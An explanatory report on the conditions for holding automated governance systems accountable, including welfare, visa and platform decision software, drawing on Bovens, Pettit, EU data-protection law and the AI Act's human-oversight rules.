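# Conditions for holding automated governance systems accountable

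## What an automated governance system is and what it means to hold one accountable

An automated governance system is software, and the organisation around it, that applies rules to many people through fully or largely automated decisions they cannot easily avoid. Welfare agencies use such systems to grant and refuse benefits, immigration authorities to sort visa applications, care services to set levels of support, and work platforms to remove drivers and couriers from their apps. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the system to make decisions in its own name. The affected persons are the people those decisions are about. Holding such a system accountable means making the deployer explain its decisions to someone who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences.

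The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Dutch ministry of education began to mechanise its student grants in the mid-1960s, and *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what followed. Before that, officials knew many applicants personally and had wide discretion. They could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department turned students down after seeing them arrive by car. Automation ended this arbitrariness, but it moved the discretion to the designers and legal staff who turned the statute into code. They could also misread the law, and an administrative court rejected the way they had translated the scheme's travel expenses into an algorithm.

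### Three marks and four test cases

The definition has three parts: the system applies rules, it applies them to many people, and those people cannot easily avoid it. Rules include both thresholds that a programmer typed in and patterns that software extracted from past cases, because either way the person affected faces a standard set before anyone looked at her circumstances. The number of people matters because a mistake in a rule recurs in every case that fits it, whereas a careless caseworker mishandles only her own cases. Difficulty of avoidance distinguishes governing people from serving them, and it is a matter of degree. A system is easy to avoid if people lose little by declining it or going elsewhere.

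A spam filter applies rules to millions of people, but the owner of a mailbox can open the junk folder, switch the filter off or change providers, so for her it is a tool. A small business whose invoices disappear into the junk folders of a dominant mail provider has no say over its recipients' filters. *Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024), a philosophical account of power exercised through software, counts email filtering among the systems that shape how people reach one another. The ordinary spam filter therefore falls outside the definition for the mailbox owner, but comes closer to it for some of the people who write to her.

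A credit score is hard to avoid if every lender consults one, but it is less clear that the score is a decision, since the scoring company only supplies a number and the bank turns down the loan. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can constitute an automated decision. The definition used here leads to the same conclusion for a different reason, because it treats the scorer and the lender as one system where lenders routinely follow the score.

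Suppose software sorts visa applications into a fast pile and a slow pile, and an officer decides every one of them. Applicants cannot apply elsewhere. All three marks are present, even though the software never refuses anybody. Whether the system meets the definition depends on what the sorting affects. If it only sets the order in which officers open the files, the software decides little beyond how long applicants wait. If the slow pile brings heavier scrutiny, and the officer sees the label before she sees the file, the software has already made part of the decision. Lazar excludes software that merely informs human decisions, such as risk scores for judges who rule on bail, because his subject is software that mediates between people, but that boundary would exclude too much from a study of accountability.

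A platform that deactivates workers clearly meets the definition, even though the workers joined by choice and may leave when they like. Lazar observes that exclusion by such an intermediary can lock a person out of a vital market. A driver who has leased a car to work through an app, in a city where all the passengers use that app, is still subject to the platform's decision despite having signed up freely.

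### Deciding and recommending

A decision is solely automated when no person has to act between the input and the effect. If a person has to adopt the software's output before anything happens, the output is a recommendation. European data-protection law has particular rules for solely automated decisions.

Baum and Laux distinguish two roles a human can have in an automated decision process, which they call a gate and a switch. She is a gate if the process can't produce a decision without her contribution, and a switch if it produces decisions by default but she can stop or change them. For example, a clerk is a gate if the software waits for her approval, and a switch if it gives her a few minutes to veto before it acts. A clerk whose sign-off is mandatory is still a gate on this account, however routine the sign-off has become.

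Knowing where a person stands in the process doesn't show whether she exercises any judgment there, and Baum and Laux themselves insist that the right position achieves little without capacity, information and authority. The standard illustration is the Dutch student grants office. By the early 1980s its officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. In practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". With Dutch speeding fines after 1990, a camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central collection agency's computers turned the files into fines without human intervention. An official looked at the case only if the driver appealed, which few drivers did. A grant decision therefore required an official's action and a fine did not, though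 a student or a driver would have struggled to notice the difference.

In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) describe a hypothetical personnel officer who rates job applicants with software. Her training has not covered the tool's limits, her managers encourage her to use it in every case, and she has no time to assess candidates independently. She accepts the ratings because she has no practical alternative. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that full automation is a poor test of which systems deserve attention. They argue that some human always controls the automation at some level, and that a partly automated risk score in criminal justice may deserve more attention than the fully automated translation of company news.

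The evidence that automation displaces officials' judgment is more mixed than the Dutch case suggests. *Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2023) found that automation reduced the discretion officials felt they had. But this reduction did not explain the change in how they enforced the rules, and the study found no empirical support for the thesis that automation curtails officials.

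A system is "largely automated" if a person signs its decisions but the outcomes would nearly always have been the same without her. Counting how often reviewers override the system's output with a different decision is not enough to establish this, since excellent software would also be overridden rarely. An evaluator also needs to know what happens to the cases the software gets wrong.

### An invented benefits agency

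In a hypothetical example, an agency's software decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. It refuses 20,000 of them, including 2,000 from people who were entitled to the money.

One in ten refused claimants is therefore wrongly refused. Yet wrong refusals make up only 2 per cent of all decisions, so if all 80,000 grants are correct, the agency can truthfully report 98 per cent accuracy. The 2,000 claimants wrongly refused receive the same letter as the 18,000 rightly refused, and nothing in the agency's files distinguishes the two groups. The example stipulates the figure of 2,000, but a real agency would have to investigate its refusals to find out how many were wrong.

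### Bovens's account of accountability

The word "accountability" has a reputation for vagueness. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a survey which found that 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the United States Congress from 2001 to 2006 had the word in their titles, and that most of them hardly used it again. The paper separates two meanings. Accountability can be a virtue, attributed as praise to officials who behave openly and fairly, or a mechanism through which somebody can call them to account. The second meaning matters here because the invented agency might have conscientious staff throughout and still leave its 2,000 claimants with nobody to turn to.

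Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor may be a person or an organisation. In large organisations, outsiders struggle to find out who did what, which is known as the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by treating the organisation as a single actor, by holding its head accountable, by singling out any member, or by holding each individual accountable for her own contribution. For a refused claimant, the agency is the obvious actor to hold accountable because it refused her, whatever part the software vendor or the ministry's lawyers played. The software is a poor candidate because it cannot owe a justification or suffer for a bad one. *Report on the Designing Accountable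 Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) discusses how software can produce and preserve evidence for when it is called to account. In Bovens's terms, the deployer has to give the account, drawing on the program's records.

The forum is whoever the actor must answer to. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political forums (such as parliaments), courts, administrative bodies (such as auditors and ombudsmen), professional peers, and "social" forums (such as interest groups and clients). He is guarded about the social kind because client panels and charities often lack any power to judge or sanction. Forums also apply different standards, so a court may find the agency's refusals lawful in the same year that the auditor finds them wasteful.

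Account-giving then proceeds in stages. The agency first has to tell the forum which rule it applied, to what data, with what result and with what justification. It must be formally or informally obliged to do this, so a voluntary press release does not count. The forum can then debate the weak points with the agency, for example by asking why the software used last year's tax record instead of this month's payslips. Next the forum passes judgment, which may be favourable. Finally, there may be consequences. A court might annul the refusals, a parliament might call for the minister's resignation, or the hearing itself might damage the director's reputation.

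Some scholars leave out the last stage, consequences, and call an actor accountable once it has reported and faced questions. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from the non-committal provision of information. He avoids the word "sanctions", since many ombudsmen cannot impose any but still secure redress, often because a parliament backs them. The example of the invented agency supports his view. If explanation were enough, the agency would be accountable once a help desk had read out the grounds of refusal to all 2,000 wronged claimants, even if it reversed none of the refusals.

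The stages can also fail separately, so consequences can follow even when no one has received a proper explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's conditions to COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates for American sentencing courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Trade secrecy blocks access to information about how it works. When the program errs, no structured forum requires its developer or the jurisdiction to justify the error. Several jurisdictions have nonetheless restricted or withdrawn such tools after criticism, so judgment partly works. Rost rates accountability here as "strained", though this is one analyst's verdict.

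### Answerability, causation, liability and transparency

Answerability is the part of accountability that requires giving reasons and responding to questions. Loi and Spielkamp divide it into one side's ability and willingness to reveal its reasons and the other side's entitlement to demand them. In their example, a personnel officer truthfully tells a rejected applicant that the software's rating seemed the fairest basis available, but she doesn't know that the tool is unsuited to the post. Answerability can be merely formal in such a case, if the applicant can question her but not the managers who imposed the tool or the company that built it.

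The people who are causally responsible for a result, meaning those who brought it about, are often not the people who must account for it. A programmer's error may have caused all 2,000 wrong refusals, but no claimant can summon the programmer. The minister who answers for the refusals in parliament may never have heard of the rule.

Legal liability is exposure to a court's order to pay, or to a penalty. It is one of several possible consequences, and courts impose it under fairly precise legal standards. Accountability can exist without liability. Bovens noted in 2007 that most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability. Those bodies still answered to parliaments and auditors. An agency can also discharge its liability while giving very little account of its actions, as when it settles a claim without explanation.

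Transparency means that information is available. Bovens treats it as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it. The invented agency could post its entire source code online, but that would not help the 2,000 claimants get their money unless a body with power over the agency read the code, asked about it and acted.

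### The five conditions

Bovens's definition describes the accountability relationship, but not the conditions it needs to work when software makes 100,000 decisions a year and the people it wrongs look like everyone else in the files. There are five candidate conditions.

- The people who review the system's decisions must have enough time, information and authority to reach a different one.
- Staff who override or report the system, and affected people who appeal against it, must be safe from retaliation.
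- Someone must have effective control, meaning the practical and legal power to change a decision, change the rule behind it or stop the system.
- The deployer must correct wrong decisions and provide redress, such as repayment, compensation or an amended record, to those it has harmed.
- Affected people must be able to challenge the rule or the system as a group, as well as disputing their own cases one at a time.

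## Why people governed by automated decisions are owed an answer

Meeting the five conditions costs money, slows decisions down and gives outsiders some power over the deployer, so an agency could fairly ask why it owes this to anyone. One of the main answers is based on the freedom of the people it governs, another on the justification of authority, and a third on the need for somebody in an organisation to bear responsibility for its acts. Each supports some of the conditions better than others.

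A thought experiment separates these arguments from complaints about bad software. Suppose the invented benefits agency buys a far more accurate system. Each year it wrongly refuses ten of the 82,000 people entitled to money, compared with 2,000 under the old software, and it makes no other mistakes. The new system gives no reasons, and nobody can challenge its decisions. If the agency still owes its claimants an answer, that obligation can't depend on a high error rate.

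### Freedom from arbitrary power

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with her. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master leaves the slave alone, but he could step in whenever he liked, and the slave has to live with that. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's definition from 1996, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. The cure is what Pettit calls "antipower", a reciprocal hold over whoever governs you. For an automated governance system the argument runs like this:

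1. A person is unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity, even if they never do.
2. A deployer can interfere in important choices of the people its system governs, by cutting off an income, a visa or a livelihood.
3. The deployer holds that power at will and with impunity unless those people can contest its use and someone can punish its abuse.
4. So people without such means are unfree, however well the deployer treats them.

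The third step draws on Pettit's conditions for tolerating discretion in officials, which Sparks and Jayaram (2022) set out in *Rule by Automation*. People must be able to contest the decision, and any abuse must be punishable. The official must be trustworthy by local standards. Citizens must have equal influence over the laws that bind the official, and those laws must rest on reasons that all can accept. Pettit thinks that when these conditions hold, a person who gets an unfavorable decision has had bad luck and is not at anyone's mercy.

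The near-perfect machine fails this test because the agency could change it tomorrow and no claimant could object. All 81,990 people it pays correctly therefore depend on the agency continuing to behave well.

Sparks and Jayaram nonetheless use the same theory to defend automation. They argue that a machine can't dominate anybody because it is not an agent and has no will. It handles every case the same way, and nobody has to flatter it. Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and a driver facing a red-light camera may pass this test more easily than one facing a traffic officer.

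The obvious reply is that the relevant will belongs to the people who set up the machine. Sparks and Jayaram answer with a point from Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, that even when the powerful write the rules to suit themselves, subjects who know the rules in advance can plan around them and need not curry favour case by case. That is a gain, but it depends on knowing the rules, and the machine in the thought experiment discloses none. Sparks and Jayaram also hold that automation reduces domination provided that the people's representatives or their delegates adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that all could accept. So even their defence of automation doesn't cover a machine that nobody can challenge.

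Some republican theorists no longer think that domination requires a particular dominator. Dorothea Gädeke, whom Sparks and Jayaram discuss, imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man or a woman, but the authorities would effectively punish him only for attacking the man, and Gädeke thinks the domination consists in that difference in standing. On this view, the ten wrongly refused claimants are dominated because they lack the standing to get anything done about their refusals, and it hardly matters whether the software has a will.

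Non-domination strongly supports effective control and collective challenge, because both let someone other than the deployer check its power. It supports redress, since a deployer that never has to remedy its wrongs acts with impunity. It also supports protection from retaliation, because a claimant who fears losing next month's payment if she complains has to defer to the deployer. It supports human judgment much less. Sparks and Jayaram would let a citizen appeal to a second automated system, and Pettit's definition doesn't clearly rule that out.

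### Authority and justification

A benefits agency binds people who never agreed to its particular decisions. According to the argument from justification, such authority is legitimate only if the people it binds can get a justification for it. A justification shows that a decision was right by some standard, while a causal explanation shows only how the decision came about. A deployer that offers only a causal explanation, or none at all, therefore exercises power without having shown any right to it.

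Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* distinguishes two views of how power is justified. In the tradition of John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, power is legitimate if suitably reasonable citizens could accept the grounds for it. Pamuk objects that this makes real citizens passive recipients of a justification that someone else has worked out. The second view treats justification as a political practice. Officials defend a policy in public, sometimes on partisan grounds, opponents attack the defence, and institutions can impose consequences if it fails. This view gives a refused claimant more, because it requires an actual place to argue.

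Pamuk opens with the "Catch and Revoke" policy, which the United States State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool reviewed foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and the department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It gave the students no evidence and did not explain what part the tool had played. A list of the phrases the tool weighed most heavily would have helped explain the revocations, but it would not have justified any of them.

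Common technical remedies have a similar gap. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for someone to get a different result, such as having more money in the bank. Pamuk imagines a child-protection algorithm that gives parents instructions for keeping their child, which might include moving house. They can hardly refuse the advice, and they can't examine it. Complying also makes the algorithm more accurate, and so harder to reform. Full technical disclosure makes people depend instead on the experts who can interpret it, and those experts often work for the companies that build the tools. Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole: why it is designed to optimize a particular measure, how well developers trained it to do so, and who gains and loses from its use.

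The near-perfect machine is a harder case for this argument than it first appears. The agency can't justify any single refusal, but it can give the public a respectable reason for using the machine, which is that it refuses only ten entitled people a year. If justification belongs at the level of the system, it is unclear why that reason isn't enough.

One difficulty is that a decision is "right" only by a standard somebody chose. Somebody decided what counts as income, and whether that includes a sister's occasional help with the rent. Claimants may reject that standard even if the machine applies it correctly. The other difficulty is that the figure of ten comes from the agency. Claimants can't take it as given, as readers of a thought experiment can, and they have no way to test it without reasons or appeals.

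The argument establishes that a deployer must defend its rule where the people under it can dispute the defence, but it does not establish a right to reasons for every output. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts substitutes where explaining each decision is infeasible: stable published principles for the whole system, short plain-language letters for serious decisions, and a predictable second look. The argument strongly supports collective challenge and giving someone the power to change the rule. It supports human judgment only modestly, since a few competent people could defend the rule without reviewing individual cases.

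Abiri addresses a slightly different subject, the widespread belief among the governed that power is rightful, which he calls "legitimacy". He cites Tom Tyler's research, which found that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly. Such belief helps predict which systems will meet resistance, but it doesn't determine what a deployer owes, because a good publicity campaign might convince people that the deployer has a right it lacks. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt warn against confusing the belief with the right, and against equating legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or efficiency.

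### Responsibility that somebody can bear

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that responsibility for what software does in public organisations has to rest with people. Officials in these organisations set aside some of their own convictions to follow the rules, and in exchange they carry little or no personal blame for the results. Responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians. This arrangement works only if everyone in the chain responds to penalties, as people do because they mind losing rank, income or liberty. Developers can make software respond to incentives, but they can just as easily remove that response or wipe the memory it relied on, so punishing software achieves nothing.

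Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which nobody bears responsibility, but people fail to notice because they mistake the software for something that can bear it. The two attribute these sinks to design choices and deny that automation makes them inevitable.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an Indian ration shop that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and denied someone food. The system did not reflect the constitutional commitment to food that should have guided it, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial.

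Engin, Gordon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), without claiming that people judge better than machines. They argue that authorisation is a relationship between human beings, so a chain of authority has to end with a human being. If one AI system reviews another, the chain gets longer but still doesn't end with anyone who can bear responsibility. This contradicts what Sparks and Jayaram allow. An appeal to a second machine might protect a citizen from an official's whims, but it wouldn't give her anyone to hold responsible.

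The agency with the near-perfect machine could try to satisfy the argument simply by declaring its director responsible for every decision. The ten claimants would then have someone to blame. But if the director cannot check or change what the machine does, she is what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine she couldn't control. Schmitz and Bryson therefore require that the people who work with a system can verify that it functions correctly, though they need not understand its mechanism. For instance, if software marks the disputed points in two documents, an official can read the documents and see whether it marked the right ones.

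If the director can switch the machine off and has staff who re-decide a sample of claims by hand, she can bear real responsibility, even though no claimant can appeal. The responsibility argument supports human judgment and effective control better than the other two arguments do, but it gives affected people very little directly. It also gives some support to protecting staff from retaliation. Schmitz and Bryson value the variety of officials' moral convictions partly because it leads some officials to question instructions or blow the whistle, and fewer will do so if they lose their jobs for it.

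### Whether accuracy would be enough

A critic may object that claimants need the right decision, and that a machine that makes fewer errors than officials serves that need better than any appeal could. Engin and colleagues grant that well-designed systems can be more consistent and easier to inspect than the bureaucracies they replace. They add that a state also fails people when it declines to use a system that would materially help them.

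Safeguards can even make decisions worse. The near-perfect machine refuses 18,010 claims a year, ten of them wrongly. Suppose the agency allows appeals, 2,000 people appeal, including all ten who were wrongly refused, and human reviewers decide 99 per cent of appeals correctly. The reviewers would correct about ten wrongful refusals but pay about 20 people who are not entitled to the money, so the number of wrong decisions would double. Paying 20 people by mistake is arguably better than leaving ten destitute, but the critic can accept that judgement about which errors are worse and ask for a machine tuned to reflect it.

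On outcomes alone, then, the critic may well be right, because the thought experiment stipulates the error rate. A real agency has to discover its error rate, partly through complaints and appeals, and its claim of accuracy is more credible when outsiders have had a fair chance to disprove it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, as Engin and colleagues recount, the government progressively removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

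Loi and Spielkamp argue that accountability matters even when an automated system has no hidden errors. They imagine a company that supplies software to a public administration. Its chief executive is a more sensitive social thinker than anyone in government, and she builds in sounder principles than the administration asked for. The community ends up better off, but Loi and Spielkamp say it has exchanged democratic self-government for a benign technocracy, because citizens can't hold the executive to account. In their view, accountability is valuable because it leads to better conduct, but also because it is part of self-government, whatever it produces. This argument will not persuade a reader who cares only about results, and Loi and Spielkamp admit that it looks weaker if the public lacks the interest or skill to take part.

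Engin and colleagues answer that better performance doesn't settle who is accountable for what a system does. They add that the better a system performs, the harder it is to second-guess and the stronger the pressure to defer to it. They would forbid delegating some decisions altogether. This "Non-Delegable Core" covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human must take part in making these decisions, because reviewing the output afterwards is too late.

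That claim goes further than the responsibility argument alone can support. A director who adopted a machine and can verify and stop it seems able to answer for its decisions without making each one. Engin and colleagues reply that whoever wrote the rules did not decide the cases they failed to foresee. This is persuasive for decisions to take a child from its parents, where an unforeseen detail may matter most. The reply is much less persuasive for a benefit with settled criteria, even though losing the benefit can be serious.

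A system's accuracy does affect what is reasonable to ask for. If ten of 82,000 claimants are wrongly refused, a light review procedure with a short deadline may be enough, but if 2,000 are, an inquiry into the rule is needed. The agency can only know how many refusals are wrong if someone can check them.

### Whether officials were any better

Officials, too, were often unaccountable. The Dutch head of department who turned students down after seeing them arrive by car exercised the kind of power that Pettit condemns. Sparks and Jayaram point to police searches on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens adopt that standard democratically and can contest its use, the phrase is so vague that the authorities will often defer to the officer's judgment. Schmitz and Bryson add that the workings of individual people are also opaque, and organisations have long supervised staff despite this.

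Even if officials exercised power that nobody could check, that does not justify machines whose decisions nobody can challenge. The remedy is to check the officials too. But the objection matters where the alternative is a caseworker whose decisions nobody reviews. Partly accountable software may be an improvement there, and a rule that imposed the five conditions only on machines could push agencies back towards unreviewed discretion. Sparks and Jayaram argue from principle and offer no data on how often such software would be an improvement.

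Automation may also make an unaccountable office worse. Pamuk observes that a claimant facing an official can speak up for herself, that advice from a person is more likely to make intuitive sense, and that people who adapt to an algorithm entrench its patterns. Engin and colleagues point to the older chain of accountability from civil servant to minister, parliament and electorate, which was slow and incomplete, but people could name who was in it. When software makes the decision, its designers, purchasers, deployers and overseers can each say that one of the others is responsible.

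### Private platforms

Pettit's definition of domination does not mention the state, so a platform that can deactivate a driver at will and with impunity dominates her, to a degree that depends on what she would lose by leaving. Hamilton applies the idea to advertising and social media, with the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour although nobody interfered with him. But the advertiser has far less power over him than the platform has over a driver with a leased car, and a theory that condemned both equally would be of little use to a regulator.

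Democratic remedies are harder to apply to private businesses. Sparks and Jayaram consider a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. In their view, the software transmits the bankers' will if citizens have no equal influence over who runs the bank, customers can't contest its decisions, and its reasons are not ones that all could accept. Taken literally, their conditions would require citizens to help choose the bank's officers. On a more modest reading, elected legislatures should give customers a right to contest decisions but let the bank choose its officers.

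The justification argument faces a different objection, which is that users signed a contract with the company. Abiri doubts that this settles much for the largest platforms, which set rules for public speech and visibility. A company can set up its own review procedures, such as Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions on the company's content decisions. These can reduce arbitrariness, and in Abiri's view they may legitimate how a platform moderates content, but they can't show why the platform should hold that power at all. Similarly, a driver's platform could give her good reasons for deactivating her but have no good answer to why one company sets the terms of work for every driver in the city.

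Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" democratic control of AI. Weak control covers only the state's own use of AI, which must be transparent, lawful and supervised by a body independent of the executive. Strong control extends to all AI systems and includes deciding whether a given area of life should have them. Libertarians object that strong control invades private property, a view he associates with Robert Nozick. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that owners rarely produce AI systems by their own labour alone, since the systems often draw on open-source code and publicly subsidised research, and sometimes on unjustly acquired data. This reply weakens an absolute claim to ownership, but it doesn't establish how much control the public may take.

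The responsibility argument applies least fully to companies, because their chain of responsibility doesn't end with elected politicians, as Schmitz and Bryson's does. Directors must still answer for their company's software, since it can't be punished there any more than in a ministry, but unless the law says otherwise, they may have to answer only to shareholders. For platforms that people can't easily leave, there is therefore a strong case for contestation, redress and protection from retaliation, but a weaker one for giving the public a say in the rule itself.

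### Two rival lists of conditions

Two papers from 2026 propose their own lists. One, by Rost, uses six dimensions from political theory. Legitimacy requires public justifications that the governed could reasonably accept. Accountability is defined as in Bovens. Corrigibility requires outside bodies with the authority to correct, constrain or halt a system, and non-domination requires that affected people keep effective means of contesting decisions. Subsidiarity places authority at the lowest level that can exercise it well. Institutional resilience means that the arrangements lose function gradually under stress rather than fail suddenly.

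Engin and colleagues name four requirements. Accountability means that a human agent or institution bears responsibility and can lose office or be overruled. Traceable authority means that an unbroken chain of authorisation leads back to the people represented. Consent requires that people be able in practice, both individually and collectively, to understand and shape the arrangements. Revisability means that people can contest decisions, someone corrects errors, and challenges reach a human authority.

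| Condition in this report | Closest dimension in Rost | Closest requirement in Engin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment with adequate resources | No separate entry, though every dimension assumes that overseers can evaluate the system | Accountability |
| Protection from retaliation | None | None |
| Effective control | Corrigibility | Revisability, and partly accountability |
| Correction and redress | Corrigibility, for correcting the system | Revisability, for correcting errors |
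| Collective challenge | Non-domination, without the collective element | Consent |

Rost's list has the advantage that he has applied it to six existing arrangements, rating each dimension from "strong" to "failing". He finds that legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, but offers this as a hypothesis, since six cases can't establish a cause. Among his other ratings for COMPAS, the American sentencing tool, corrigibility is "adequate" because authorities have managed to rein in such tools. Non-domination is "strained" because defendants can't contest the algorithm's inputs and have little recourse beyond an ordinary appeal. Authorities can therefore control a system that the people under it can't effectively challenge, which is a good reason to treat effective control and collective challenge as separate conditions.

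Subsidiarity and resilience have no counterpart among the five conditions. Resilience affects whether accountability lasts, since an appeal office can't protect people if it collapses in a busy month. Subsidiarity seems less essential, because a national agency can answer to its claimants as fully as a local one, although a local one may understand them better.

A more serious gap concerns traceable authority, because none of the five conditions requires a good answer to the question of who had the right to introduce an AI system. In the United Kingdom, Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls data protection and medical device regulation. Engin and colleagues argue that the authority for an AI system in a Scottish hospital therefore doesn't pass through the body with the democratic mandate for the health service. Patients could reasonably ask who had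 the right to introduce the system even if it had well-resourced reviewers, a working off-switch and generous compensation, and collective challenge would give them a way to raise the question.

Both rival lists are less specific about the people who have to make accountability work. They cover correcting systems and errors, but neither makes compensation a separate requirement. Neither has an entry for retaliation, although non-domination is the reason to include one, because a right of appeal does little for a driver who expects to lose her work for using it.

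## Human judgment with enough time, information and authority

Resourced judgment means that a human reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to overrule the software. Suppose the invented benefits agency sends every refusal to a reviewer before the letter goes out, and the software has refused a claim because the claimant earned too much. To judge the refusal for herself, the reviewer needs the payslips as well as the software's conclusion, and enough time to read them. She needs to know the benefit rules and the kinds of claim the software tends to get wrong. If she decides that the claimant is entitled to the money, she also needs the authority to grant it.

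A reviewer who lacks time, information or authority can do little more than sign off on the software's decision. If she can't see evidence such as payslips, she can only guess whether the decision is right. If she has the evidence but only two minutes per file, she will probably trust the software. Without authority, she may have to send a refusal she can see is wrong. In each case, the file will show the same human approval as if she had checked the decision properly.

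Reviewers can also lose their independence gradually. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could have formed the same judgment without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own view of the case could have done so. They contrast her with a clinician who has long used software that predicts which intensive-care patients are in danger. The software has shaped her sense of what danger looks like, so it influences her judgment even when she overrides an alert. A benefits reviewer who has seen thousands of claims flagged for undeclared income might likewise start to look for that first. More time per file wouldn't fix this, but deciding some files before seeing the software's output might help.

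### What European law requires

*Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions. A deployer may fully automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. The deployer must then protect the person's rights by other means, which may include letting them obtain human intervention.

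An agency can pay someone to click "approve" on every refusal, then argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because its decisions are not "solely" automated. Regulators have tried to prevent this. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK regulator's view that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside the article. The UK has since replaced Article 22 in its own law. Under *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making*, a decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement".

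The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, migration and access to essential services. Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider, the company that develops the system, must build it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

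Article 26, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That sentence does not mention time. A regulator could treat time as part of the necessary support, but an agency could argue that it has met the requirement by paying for a training course and a help desk.

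These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems for benefits and visas would normally come under the 2027 date. Some may have longer, since the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities. Until then, the Act requires rather little of a deployer's reviewers. Deployers already have to support their staff's "AI literacy", as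 Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes, but reviewers with that training may still have too little time for each file.

Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as concerning whether a person took part in the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as concerning whether that person's oversight was effective. On their reading, a well-prepared reviewer who monitors software that refuses claims by default, and who can step in, may protect claimants better than a clerk who has to approve every refusal but reads none of them.

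### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He argues that people can't do the checking that all three approaches assume, and that the rules then make a flawed system look safe enough to use.

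The first failure starts when an agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this mismatch in 1983. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. Green cites a study of London police using live facial recognition, who judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation. If Green is right, Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of the bias is a weak remedy.

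The second failure Green identifies concerns who escapes scrutiny. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a risk tool, in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that is never allowed to change one is useless. He thinks the court should have settled its doubts about the tool's accuracy instead of passing them to sentencing judges.

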